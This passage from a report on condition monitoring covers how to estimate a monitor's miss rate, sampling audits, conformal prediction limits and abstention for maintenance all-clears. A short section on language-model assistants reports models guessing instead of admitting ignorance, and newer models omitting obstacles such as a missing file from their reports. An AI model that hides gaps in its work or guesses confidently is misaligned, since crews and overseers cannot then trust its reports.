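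A better detector would have made little difference at some of these points. Even if Norfolk Southern's spike rule had been perfect, an overloaded analyst could still have missed the alert. A lower fixed limit of 100°F would have caught the bearing at Salem, but it would also have stopped more trains with sound bearings. If the extra alerts had gone to the same analyst, that person might have missed the one for the failing bearing.

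Scheduled inspections would have helped in some of these cases. Opening the gearbox or taking the Titan's hull apart offered a real chance of finding the damage. But a weekly or monthly inspection cannot be relied on to catch a bearing that goes from a normal reading to failure in little more than an hour, and a mechanic cannot routinely look at the separator inside a sealed battery cell. For those faults, keeping the old schedule gives little protection, and safety depends on the monitor or on replacing the part.

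A monitor that isn't working is the easiest cause to deal with. If the Bolts had transmitted their software version to General Motors, the company could have found the faulty installations much sooner. OceanGate sensibly tested its acoustic sensors sometimes by striking the titanium rings at the ends of the hull, but it could not repair a dead sensor without dismantling the submersible.

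## Whether the rate of false reassurance can be known in advance

Before deciding whether to drop a check, an operator needs to know the monitor's miss rate. The rate can't be worked out from accident reports, so the operator has to estimate it from tests or service records. That takes a large number of faulty parts, which operators of dangerous equipment work hard to avoid. Someone also has to look inside parts that the monitor passed as sound, and operators seldom pay for that.

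### One miss in 25 engines

Sharma's test on simulated jet engines shows how little a small sample can establish. Sharma counted an engine as needing maintenance if it had 30 or fewer cycles left, and treated a model estimate of 30 or fewer as a warning. Of the 100 test engines, 25 needed maintenance. The model warned about 24 of them and gave the other an all-clear. It also raised three false alarms among the other 75 engines.

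One miss in 25 faulty engines is a miss rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 20%. A model that misses 200 of every 1,000 faulty engines would do this well or better in about 3% of such tests, and a model that misses one of every 1,000 would do this badly or worse in about 2%.

Sharma also reports no misses at a threshold of 20 cycles, and calls that threshold more conservative. But lowering the threshold to 20 cycles means the model warns about fewer engines, so it can't miss fewer of the same 25. That result must cover only a smaller group, the engines with 20 or fewer cycles left. Even if the model had caught all 25, its true miss rate could still be 11%.

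That last figure comes from a short calculation. If a monitor misses a fraction *m* of faulty parts, the chance that it catches all *n* parts in a test is (1 − *m*) to the power *n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of parts needed to rule out a miss rate of *m* with 95% confidence:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*) ≈ 3 / *m*

To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, a monitor has to catch about 300 faulty parts in a row, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 0.1%, it has to catch about 3,000. If it misses one part, the test for 1% needs about 470 faulty parts in total.

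The 300 faults also have to be separate cases of the kind in question. A monitor that catches all of 290 worn bearings and 10 cracked shafts could still miss a quarter of future cracked shafts.

### Resnikoff's conundrum

Such numbers are hardest to get for the most critical parts, because crews replace those parts before they fail. Resnikoff's *Mathematical Aspects of Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), quoted in Reliabilityweb's *maintenance management*, is the classic statement of this problem. People who design maintenance programmes most want information about critical failures. But critical failures can kill, and no organisation can accept deaths in order to get better data. The designer must therefore aim for less than one expected death over the equipment's planned life. Any data on critical failures that do emerge are "evidence of the failure of the maintenance program". Resnikoff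 concludes that the designer has to work without such data.

Nowlan and Heap made a similar point in the same year about age limits for parts. After the first serious failure, an operator has to take preventive measures, so the data needed to work out a safe age never build up. Data on minor failures do build up, because crews let these failures happen when they don't matter much. An operator may then be tempted to apply a miss rate measured on cheap fans to a rotor gearbox.

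The problem persists in machine learning research. Tinga (2025), in *Practical Application of Predictive Maintenance*, estimates that researchers developed and tested about 95% of published methods on artificial benchmark data, mainly because real critical equipment rarely runs to failure. One of Tinga's examples is the NASA simulator that generated the data for Sharma's engines.

The conundrum is somewhat less absolute for monitors than for failures. If an inspector finds a crack in an axle that the monitor passed as sound, the operator learns of a miss without anyone being hurt. While the monitor and the scheduled inspections run side by side, every inspection also tests the monitor, which is a good reason for a long overlap before any check is dropped. An operator who drops the inspection gives up the best source of evidence on whether dropping it was safe.

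### All-clears that nobody checks

Even when faults are common enough to count, the records can omit most of the misses. Suppose 1,000 parts receive an all-clear and 10 of them have a hidden fault. Two of the 10 fail in service, and those failures are recorded. Crews replace the other eight at the normal age and scrap them without looking inside. An engineer working from the records would find two wrong all-clears in 1,000, a false omission rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is 1%.

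The calculated miss rate is also too low. If the monitor also warned correctly about 90 faulty parts, it missed 10 out of 100, or 10%. But the records contain only 92 faulty parts and two misses, so the engineer would calculate 2.2%. If the crews had replaced all 10 missed parts on schedule before they failed, the recorded miss rate would be zero, even though the monitor had still missed 10% of the faulty parts.

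Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. Doctors usually do the definitive test on patients whose first test was positive, and on few of the others. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), a tutorial, treats the definitive results that were never collected as missing data and describes statistical corrections. Many corrections assume that the decision to do the definitive test depended only on information in the patient's records.

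That assumption often fails in a workshop, because a mechanic may open a gearbox that sounded wrong and never record the noise. The bias can then go the other way and overstate the rate. If crews open 20 of the 1,000 parts because of odd noises and find five faults, a quarter of the all-clears they checked were wrong, which is 25 times the true rate.

### Opening a random sample

The remedy is to choose at random which all-clears to check. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for software that searches hospital records for patients with a particular condition. Clinicians read the full chart of every patient the software flags and of a random sample of those it doesn't.

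The same design works for machines. If a monitor clears *N* parts, and a crew opens *m* of them at random and finds *c* faults, the estimated number of misses is *c* × *N* / *m*. In the example above, a crew that opened 100 of the 1,000 parts and found one fault would estimate 10 misses. With 90 hits, that gives a miss rate of 10%, which is correct.

But the crew might not get that answer, because a sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of containing none of the 10 faults. A larger sample is more dependable. The next table uses a hypothetical 10,000 all-clears, of which 100 were given despite a fault.

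| All-clears opened at random | Faults the crew can expect to find | Chance of finding none | Highest plausible false omission rate if the crew finds none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost zero | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 30 | almost zero | 0.1% |

Three hundred inspections are affordable for many kinds of part. If the false omission rate is 1%, they would find at least one missed fault about 19 times out of 20. An audit is well worth the money for a fleet with a rate that high.

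Auditing a sample of all-clears works much less well when faults are very rare. The monitor in the opening section gave about 9,782 all-clears, and two were wrong. A crew that opened 300 of the cleared parts would have about a 6% chance of finding either fault. If it found neither, it couldn't rule out as many as 96 misses, which, given the monitor's 18 hits, would be a miss rate of 84%. The crew would have to open about 2,900 parts to have an even chance of finding at least one of the two faults.

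Supporters of fewer checks point out that opening parts carries its own risks. 2,900 needless strip-downs could easily cause more than two faults. The method also relies on correct inspections. Tang and colleagues assume that a clinician who reads the chart is always right. If a mechanic overlooks 15% of the faults in opened parts, the estimated number of misses will be about 15% too low.

A crew that can make only a few inspections can get more from them by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. Of 10,000 all-clears, perhaps 1,000 had readings close to the warning threshold. The crew might inspect 200 of those and only 100 of the other 9,000. Each fault found in the first group then counts as five in the estimate, and each fault found in the second counts as 90. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that this targeting made estimates more precise when misses were concentrated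 in particular risk groups, but helped little when the risk score predicted misses poorly.

This is a serious limitation for monitors, because a fault that the sensor can't register produces ordinary readings and so falls in the group of 9,000. Each such fault the crew finds adds 90 to the estimated number of misses, but they will usually find none. Targeting helps find faults that the monitor nearly detected, but finding the ones it can't detect requires a large sample of ordinary readings.

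An audit costs less if it uses parts that crews are replacing anyway. Tinga recommends that experts examine these parts, mainly to learn whether they were replaced too early. The same examination would have found the eight hidden faults in the example without disturbing any machine in service. However, replaced parts are older than the rest of the fleet's, so their false omission rate will probably overstate the rate for younger parts. A fault may also have started after the last all-clear, so the examiner has to judge how long it has been there.

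### When conditions change

Even a carefully measured miss rate applies only to the conditions and faults it was measured on. Sharma's count of hits and misses covers 25 engines, all from the simplest of four simulated sets. Every engine in that set runs at sea level and develops the same fault, wear in the high-pressure compressor. The hardest set has six operating conditions and adds a fault in the fan. For engines close to failure, the model's typical error was about 40% larger on the hardest set than on the simplest.

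In that simplest set, every engine used for training also had compressor wear. A model trained on it might warn about an engine with a worn fan because the readings look unusual, or it might classify those readings as healthy. The 4% miss rate can't be used to tell which is more likely.

Operators can at least estimate an upper limit on the share of failures that will be of a new kind. If the last 50 failures in a fleet were all of known kinds, the rule of three suggests a limit of about 6%. A monitor that misses all failures of new kinds could then have a miss rate about 6 percentage points higher than in tests on known faults. The limit holds only if the fleet keeps doing the same work, so an airline that moves its aircraft to a dusty airport has to start counting again.

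### Making failures on purpose

More hopeful engineers reply that nobody has to wait for failures, because a laboratory can produce them. One method is the seeded-fault test, which uses a deliberately damaged part. The FAA already accepts such tests as evidence for a maintenance credit. Tinga describes a test bench on which colleagues recorded a centrifugal pump, first healthy and then with various bearing faults, misalignment, imbalance and cavitation (vapour bubbles forming in the liquid). Because they set up each fault themselves, they know which fault, if any, is present in each recording.

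Seeded faults can expose a bad monitor in a few tests, although proving that a monitor is good takes hundreds. If a monitor misses 30% of faults, a test with only 10 seeded faults has a 97% chance of producing at least one miss.

A monitor that catches every fault on a quiet laboratory bench may miss some in an engine room, where other machines can disturb the readings. The quiet is therefore a drawback for estimating a miss rate. Tinga counts it as an advantage because the readings are undisturbed, which helps someone who wants to learn what a fault looks like.

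Another option is to let some real equipment fail. The Dutch Ministry of Defence is postponing fuel injector replacement on a fleet of diesel engines. Each engine has several injectors and keeps running if one fails, and the crews store spares nearby. Tinga suggests starting with the oldest parts in a fleet, so that operators learn how they fail before the others reach that age. This is a sensible way to collect data on injectors, but as Tinga acknowledges, it can't be used for parts whose failure would be severe.

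Laboratories can also wear parts out faster than normal service would. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, put the cost of accelerated life tests for jet engines at millions of dollars, while running batteries to the end of their life takes months or years. Three hundred engine tests would clearly cost too much. Extra load or heat may also cause a different fault from the one that develops in service.

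Knowing how a part wears can reduce the data needed. Le and Nguyen estimate how many complete histories, from new to failed, a model needs to predict remaining useful life with a given accuracy. For one common type of neural network, they predict that building in the correct physics of wear would cut the number by 93%. Their estimates are rough. For one benchmark, they predict that about 200 histories would reduce the typical error to 20 cycles, but existing models trained on 100 have already reached 12 to 14.

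More importantly, these savings apply to training a model, and Le and Nguyen measure success by average error. Using physics may produce a better monitor from fewer failures, but a tester still needs about 300 faults to show from test results alone that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of them.

Pooling data is the most promising way to reach 300 faults. If one operator finds three faults of one kind each year, a hundred such operators would together find 300 a year. They would all have to describe the faults in the same way, and Tinga reports that even published datasets describe faults and operating conditions inconsistently. Tinga has started the Dutch Prognostics Lab project to set a standard format.

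A pooled figure can hide large differences between operators. Suppose 90% of faults come from operators whose monitors miss 1% of them, and the other 10% come from operators in harsher conditions, whose monitors miss 20%. The pooled miss rate is 2.9%, which overstates the rate for the first group and dangerously understates it for the second.

### Borrowing from another machine

Transfer learning can help an operator whose own machine has never failed. Engineers train a detector on a similar machine that has failed, then adapt it using healthy readings from the operator's machine. Wang, Li and Shi (2026) tested this approach in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*.

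The researchers used recordings of two ball bearings of different types, run to failure on the same rig at the same speed but under different loads. The first bearing ran for about 17 minutes and the second for about an hour. They took the last 40 seconds of each recording. They trained the detector on both healthy and faulty readings from the first bearing, but on only eight seconds of healthy readings from the second. For each twentieth-of-a-second window in the second bearing's remaining 32 seconds, the detector then predicted whether the bearing would be faulty two seconds later.

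The full method trains a neural network with four aims. The network has to separate healthy from faulty windows on the first bearing. It has to describe the windows in a way that prevents a second network from telling which bearing they came from. A third term reduces the remaining statistical differences between the two bearings. The last one penalises the network for calling the second bearing's healthy windows faulty. Wang and colleagues trained each version five times and averaged the results:

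| Version | Faulty windows missed | Warnings that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No transfer | 50% | 100% |
| Statistical matching only | 48% | 96% |
| Second network only | 27% | 92% |
| Second network and statistical matching | 26% | 92% |
| Full method | 29% | almost 100% |

Transfer clearly helped, since the full method found 71% of the faulty windows and the detector without transfer found 50%. Adding the penalty for false alarms removed nearly all of them but raised the share of faulty windows the method missed from 26% to 29%. By the researchers' cost calculation, this trade-off is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed window. For a part whose failure could kill someone, the version without the penalty would be the better choice.

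The test contained about 2,000 faulty windows, but they all come from one bearing, and each window shares 80% of its readings with the next. For the rule of three, this is a sample of one failure, so the percentages are less precise than the number of windows suggests. Repeating the training five times shows how much the result depends on chance in the training, but not how much it would change with another bearing.

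Missing 29% of windows is also different from missing 29% of failing bearings. Every version flagged some of the faulty windows, so every version gave some warning about this bearing. A maintenance crew needs the first warning early enough to act on it, and the share of windows missed doesn't show when that warning came.

New conditions can push the errors in either direction. In further tests, Wang and colleagues added artificial interference, a steady vibration of the kind that nearby shafts and motors produce, and the four simpler versions flagged almost every window, healthy or faulty. An operator would notice that within minutes. On the original recording, the detector without transfer missed half the faulty windows and raised no false alarms, so an operator would have had no reason to doubt it.

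Wang and colleagues also found, in a theoretical analysis, that healthy readings from the new machine are enough to put an upper limit on false alarms among those readings. They don't provide a similar limit for misses, because they contain no information about what a fault on that machine will look like. The researchers could calculate the 29% only because the second bearing also failed, so an operator using the detector on a new machine would have no such figure.

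## How a system can state how sure it is

A miss rate describes a monitor's record over many parts, but a crew has to decide about one part. They can't judge from a bare "healthy" or "25 cycles left" whether the all-clear is safe or marginal. The system could give the chance that the part will fail before the next check, or report that it can't estimate this. Several methods produce such answers, but they tend to be least reliable for the parts that most need action.

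### Remaining useful life as a range

In the earlier example, an engine has an estimated 25 cycles left and its shop visit is 20 cycles away. Suppose the actual lives of engines with that estimate follow a bell curve centred on 25 cycles with a standard deviation of 6, so that about two thirds last between 19 and 31. The chance of failure before the visit is then about 20%. With the same estimate, the chance would be 0.6% if the standard deviation were 2 cycles and 31% if it were 10.

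A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. With the standard deviation of 6, the 5% quantile is about 15 cycles, so 95% of such engines last longer. The 1% quantile is about 11. An all-clear should require a low quantile, not just the mean, to fall after the next check. If only the mean had to fall after the check, an engine with an estimate of 20 cycles would pass despite an even chance of failing before it. To keep the risk to 1%, the estimate would have to be at least 34 cycles.

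The choice of quantile determines how much risk is accepted. Relying on the 10% quantile means that up to one part in ten could fail before the next check, which may be acceptable for a fan but not for a rotor gearbox. Very low quantiles are the hardest to estimate because few parts fail that early.

Sharma's model of simulated jet engines predicts a mean and a variance for each engine's life. Training penalises a large error more heavily when the predicted variance is small, which pushes the model towards a larger variance where its errors are large. Sharma reports that the 95% intervals contained the true life 93.5% to 95.2% of the time.

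Other figures from the same model make that result harder to interpret. On the simplest set of engines, the model's stated standard deviation averaged 8.4 cycles, but its typical error was 16.2. If the stated ranges were right, the two figures should be about equal, unless the model gave much wider ranges to the engines it got badly wrong. The model overestimated the life of 35 of the 100 engines, once by 50.3 cycles, about six times the average standard deviation.

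Sharma suggests scheduling maintenance when the chance that an engine has fewer than 10 cycles left exceeds 5%. For an engine with the average standard deviation, this happens when the estimate of remaining life falls below about 24 cycles. This kind of rule is sensible, but an operator should replace the 10 with the number of cycles until the next visit. Sharma also suggests an extra inspection when the standard deviation exceeds 15% of the estimate. At the average standard deviation, every engine with an estimate below 56 cycles would get an extra inspection.

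### Good on average, wrong for the dangerous group

Stated probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the predicted event happens. Of the parts that a calibrated system gives a 2% risk of failure, about 2% fail.

A system can look well calibrated on average and still be dangerous. Suppose it correctly gives 9,900 of 10,000 parts a 1% risk of failing before the next check, but gives the other 100 a 2% risk when their true risk is 10%. Its average error over all the parts is only 0.08 percentage points, but it understates the risk for those 100 parts fivefold.

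The total failure count would hardly reveal this, because the system predicts 101 failures and about 109 will occur, a difference that chance could easily explain. An engineer who looked only at the 100 parts would expect two failures and find about ten, far too many to be luck. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each type of part, age group and level of stated risk. Training choices can also upset calibration. A model trained on extra copies of faulty examples will overestimate the risk of a fault unless engineers correct for the extra copies.

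The same problem affects predicted ranges for remaining life. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested several methods on simulated jet engines. One method's 95% intervals contained the true remaining life 95% of the time overall. When the researchers grouped the results by remaining life, the intervals contained the true value 85% of the time in the worst group.

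### Conformal prediction with nine engines

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a limit that should hold with a chosen probability. It works with any model, including one whose own stated probabilities are poor. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, applied it to the simulated jet engines. Their intervals have an upper and a lower end, but an all-clear needs only the lower one. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a one-sided form of this kind, which would work as follows for engines:

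1. Set aside some engines that ran to failure and that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. For each one, subtract its actual remaining life from the model's estimate. A positive result means that the model overestimated.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest.
4. With *n* engines and an accepted error rate *α*, take the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
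5. Subtract that result from each new estimate to get a lower limit.

Suppose the results for nine engines, in cycles, are −12, −8, −5, −3, 0, 2, 4, 7 and 11, and the operator accepts an error rate of 10%. Since 10 × 0.9 = 9, the operator uses the ninth result, which is 11. If the next visit is 20 cycles away, an engine with an estimate of 34 cycles can wait for it because its lower limit is 34 − 11 = 23, but an engine with an estimate of 25 can't because its limit is 14.

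If the new engine is of the same kind as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. So that error has a one in ten chance of being the largest, and the engine will fail before its limit only if it is.

Nine engines are too few for a stricter limit. An error rate of 1% needs at least 99 engines, and 0.1% needs at least 999. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give much poorer results. With nine engines, there is about a 13% chance that the limit will hold for fewer than 80% of new engines. With 99, a 90% limit will usually hold for between about 83% and 95% of new engines.

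This basic method subtracts the same 11 cycles from every estimate, although estimates tend to be more accurate close to failure. A variant trains the model to predict quantiles and then corrects them using the calibration set, so the margin can differ between engines. In Javanmardi and Hüllermeier's tests, this variant gave the narrowest intervals on average.

The calibration set has to consist of whole engines. An engine produces hundreds of readings, and if some go in the training set and others in the calibration set, the model's errors look too small because it was trained on the same engine. When Lawal and colleagues deliberately split engines this way, the share of true lives inside the basic method's 95% intervals fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the worst group.

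### A limit for the faulty parts alone

Conformal prediction can also classify parts as "sound" or "faulty", but the ordinary version is badly suited to rare faults. It keeps each label whose predicted probability reaches a cut-off, which is set using all the calibration cases. Nearly all of those cases are sound parts, so if the model gives most sound parts a very high probability of being sound, the cut-off could be as high as 99%. A faulty part with a predicted 95% chance of a fault would then lose the label "faulty".

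Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured this on 15 datasets. In one, on Scania trucks, 1.7% of the 76,000 records had an air pressure system failure. With a 90% target, the ordinary method kept the label "faulty" for only 0.8% of the failures. It could still meet the target overall because so few trucks were faulty. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found the same problem in data on drugs that failed clinical trials because they were toxic, where the method covered 4.2% of the toxic drugs.

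However, the 0.8% is not a detection rate. The misses are the faulty trucks labelled only "sound", and there could be far fewer of them than the 0.8% suggests. The part with a 95% chance of a fault, for example, keeps neither label, and Singh and colleagues send such cases to a person.

The remedy is to set a separate cut-off using the faulty cases alone. Suppose the calibration set has nine faulty trucks, and the model gives them fault probabilities of 96%, 91%, 84%, 70%, 55%, 41%, 30%, 18% and 8%. For a 90% target, the rule again uses the most extreme of the nine, so the cut-off is 8%. A truck at 8% or more keeps the label "faulty", so only a truck below 8% can get an all-clear. On average, at most one faulty truck in ten will fall below the cut-off.

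On the Scania data, this raised the share of failures that kept the label from 0.8% to 89.8%, but it also sent 34.1% of cases to technicians. A fleet of 10,000 trucks with the same failure rate would need about 3,400 reviews for about 170 faulty trucks. An operator can also set separate cut-offs for particular faults or depots, since *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same guarantee for any fixed set of groups. But each group needs its own calibration cases, and Singh and colleagues advise against relying on the plain method with fewer than 50 faulty cases.

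*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to other kinds of error, including the miss rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting that keeps the average error on the calibration set, plus a small allowance for its size, within a target. If a setting misses *k* of *n* faulty parts, it is acceptable for a target miss rate *α* when

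(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 99 faulty parts and a target of 5%, the monitor may miss at most four. With 19, it may miss none. With fewer than 19, no setting qualifies, so the monitor has to warn about every part.

For a single part, risk control gives the same cut-off as the method based on faulty cases alone. It is more useful when one inspection can contain several faults. In a photograph of a wing with five cracks, for example, the error is the share of cracks missed. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies risk control to finding railway signals in images.

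Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a target of missing 10% of each growth's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but those figures imply that the miss rate was above 10% in roughly 45% of the splits. An operator who can't accept a miss rate above 10% should therefore set a lower target.

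### When new cases differ from past ones

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption fails when a fleet moves to a hotter climate or develops a new fault.

Lawal and colleagues used seven engineering datasets to test how well 12 methods for stating uncertainty hold up when conditions change. When the new cases resembled the old ones, the 95% intervals from the conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. When the new cases lay outside the old conditions, the intervals from the 11 methods that always give an answer contained the true value, on average, only 40% to 75% of the time. Tuning the methods on the old data didn't reliably help.

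One dataset concerned wear in the compressor of a ship's gas turbine. The models were trained on data from speeds of up to 21 knots and tested at speeds of 24 to 27. One method's intervals contained every true value, but only because they were twice as wide as the whole range of values in the data. The setting that worked best at lower speeds gave narrower intervals, but they contained only 80% of the true values. Data from lower speeds therefore can't show which setting is right at 27 knots.

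Models built from decision trees instead treat any reading beyond their training range as if it were at the edge of that range, so the estimate stops changing while the machine gets worse. On a dataset of yacht hull resistance at high speed, none of the true values fell inside the tree-based methods' intervals.

Intervals don't always widen when the data comes from a source the model wasn't trained on. In *SteelAgent* (2026), a study of steel strength, 90% intervals contained only 37.6% of the true values from a source left out of the training data. Across all the tests, the average width varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals. The study suggests keeping a running count of how often the intervals contain the true value. That works well when a laboratory measures the steel soon afterwards, but for a gearbox that runs for years, the count may reveal the problem too late.

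A new fault can be harder to recognise than a new operating condition, because each reading may still be within its familiar range. Lawal and colleagues trained models on engines with compressor wear and tested them on a set of engines that also included fan wear. One method compares new readings with old ones and can decline to answer. It declined in 37% of cases, and its intervals contained the true life in 97% of the rest. The method did well in this test, but it offers no guarantee when a new fault leaves the readings looking ordinary.

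### When the system should report that it can't tell

Abstention gives the system a third answer besides "act" and "no action". For an all-clear, several conditions should trigger it:

- The low quantile of remaining life falls before the next check, although the mean falls after it.
- The conformal method leaves both "sound" and "faulty" in its answer, or neither.
- A reading is outside the range of the calibration data, or too few calibration cases resemble this one.
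- A sensor is missing, out of date or has failed a self-test.
- The machine has changed in a way that the data don't cover, such as a new type of work or a major repair.

If a system displays "cannot tell" and nobody has to respond, the machine keeps running just as it would after an all-clear. It is safer to go ahead with the scheduled check by default, or to have someone inspect the part by a stated date.

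A monitor that abstains too often is useless. In tests under new conditions, the method that could decline to answer did so in 85% of cases on average. This was usually right, since the old data contained little information about those conditions. But the answers it did give were not always reliable. On a dataset of concrete strength, it answered only 3% of cases, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in 67% of those.

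Each abstention also takes up someone's time. Suppose a depot handles 200 cases a day and the system abstains on 34% of them, leaving 68 to review. If a technician can review 20 a day, the depot needs four technicians, because three would fall further behind every day. Singh and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers make more mistakes.

One proposal is to raise the accepted error rate when there are too few reviewers, so that the system abstains less often. That may suit a bank looking for fraud. But for a part whose failure can kill, it would mean missing more faults whenever staff are short, and taking some machines out of service would be safer.

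### What a low quantile costs

*Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues, March 2026) shows how expensive caution can be. "Calibration" here has its older sense of adjusting an instrument so that it reads correctly. The study used the simulated jet engine data as a stand-in for instruments that drift. It set artificial limits for the sensor readings and defined a *violation* as a reading that passed its limit.

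They compared four ways of deciding when to calibrate. One waited for a violation, and one used a fixed schedule. The other two calibrated when the forecast time left before a violation fell below a margin. One used a single best estimate (a point forecast), and the other used the 10% quantile. Each calibration added 1 to a method's total penalty, and each violation added 5.

| Policy | Calibrations | Violations | Cost |
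| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a violation | 289 | 289 | 1,734 |
| Fixed schedule | 417 | 289 | 1,862 |
| Point forecast | 743 | 90 | 1,193 |
| 10% quantile | 2,386 | 26 | 2,516 |

Switching from the point forecast to the low quantile prevented 64 violations but required 1,643 more calibrations, or about 26 for each violation prevented. The switch is therefore worthwhile only if preventing one violation justifies at least 26 extra calibrations. That may well be true of a pressure gauge on a boiler, but not of a kitchen scale.

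The number of calibrations needed to prevent each further violation varied widely across the other three sets of simulated data. It was about 10 and 12 on the two sets with changing flight conditions, where the point forecast missed many violations, and about 100 on the remaining set, where the point forecast left only 13. A low quantile is most valuable where the point forecast is poor, but it doesn't make a poor forecast safe, since 823 violations remained out of 3,451 on the hardest set.

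The quantile may not account for the whole difference in results, because it and the point forecast came from different kinds of neural network. A larger margin on the point forecast would also have prevented more violations, and Parthasarathy and colleagues don't compare the two forecasts at the same number of calibrations. The fixed schedule's result is also odd, because its 417 calibrations prevented no violations. The simulation may not have included the effects each calibration would have had.

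### Language models that guess

A language-model assistant can write "no action needed" in the same confident tone whether or not it has grounds to. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess by asking them factual questions in fields such as engineering, law and health, and letting them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

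The rate differs greatly among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's October and November results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, both at maximum effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm has since removed the easiest questions, so the September figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

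Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first answers 59%, or about 24, wrongly and admits it doesn't know the rest. The second answers only 4%, or about two, wrongly, so it is much safer to ask about an unfamiliar gearbox. These rates can't be used as miss rates, because the test covers general knowledge and not sensor readings. They do show that an operator can't assume a leading model will admit what it doesn't know.

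An assistant may also fail to mention that it lacked data. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. In maintenance, an assistant that couldn't open the vibration file might write "no abnormality found", which would be true only of the files it had read. Ordinary software should therefore check which inputs arrived and add that list to the message, so that the crew doesn't depend on the model to mention a gap.

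### Rewriting "healthy"

A better message tells the crew how far they can rely on it. Here is a made-up example for a gearbox that a simpler system would label "healthy":

For example, a system could advise no action on gearbox 4 before 14 March 2027 and estimate the chance of failure before then at about 0.2% (likely range 0.07% to 0.44%), for the faults it can detect. Its message would state that it cannot detect cracks in the housing, loose mounting bolts or corrosion. It would also state that the advice is based on oil temperature and vibration data from two sensors, collected from 1 to 5 December 2026, and that the third vibration sensor has sent no data since 20 November. The advice would expire on 14 March 2027, or at once if the gearbox is repaired or runs above 1,500 rpm. If no new message has arrived by 14 March, the gearbox should be inspected.

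The probability has to come from comparable cases. In this example, the operator has records of 3,000 earlier all-clears for the same type of gearbox. Each was made without the third sensor and was followed by an inspection or a failure. Six of the gearboxes had failed or were about to, which gives the 0.2% and the range. If all the records came from gearboxes with three working sensors, the system would have no basis for the figure and should abstain.

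The expiry date should come before a low quantile of the remaining life. It must also allow for faults that could start tomorrow, so the P-F interval limits how late it can be. The planner can use the list of undetectable faults to see which scheduled checks the message can't replace. If the list includes loose mounting bolts, for example, the planner has a reason to keep the monthly check with a wrench.

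Little direct evidence shows whether crews would use such a message well. Singh and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and colleagues in which experts and a model made better decisions together when the experts saw a short list of possible answers from a conformal method. Choosing from a short list is easier than weighing a small probability against a list of undetectable faults, and a crew that sees 200 long messages a day may read only the first line. An operator could test this by giving some crews the bare word and others the full message for the same machines, including a few with known faults. The operator would then count how many of the faulty machines each group inspects.

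## Whether people go on checking after a machine reports nothing wrong

All three positions depend on people to catch some of the faults a monitor misses. But an inspector can arrive on the scheduled day and still look less carefully because the machine reported nothing wrong.

Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly with students in simulated cockpits and control rooms and with clinicians reading X-ray images. None of the experiments below involved mechanics or track inspectors, and all predate language-model assistants. The experiments show how checking can go wrong, but their percentages can't be applied directly to a maintenance depot.

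### Responding to warnings and to silence

People can follow a monitor in two ways. *Compliance* is acting when it warns, and *reliance* is taking no action while it is silent. The distinction comes from Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

In principle, how far a mechanic complies with warnings should depend on the share of warnings that are right, and how far they rely on all-clears should depend on the false omission rate, which is the share of all-clears that are wrong. In the opening example of 10,000 parts, 18 of about 218 warnings were right and 2 of about 9,782 all-clears were wrong. A mechanic who knew this would expect most warnings to be false and would rely on nearly every all-clear.

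In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a task that resembled running a production plant, with a warning indicator to help them. The students partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but those with worthless warnings kept responding to them until the end of the experiment.

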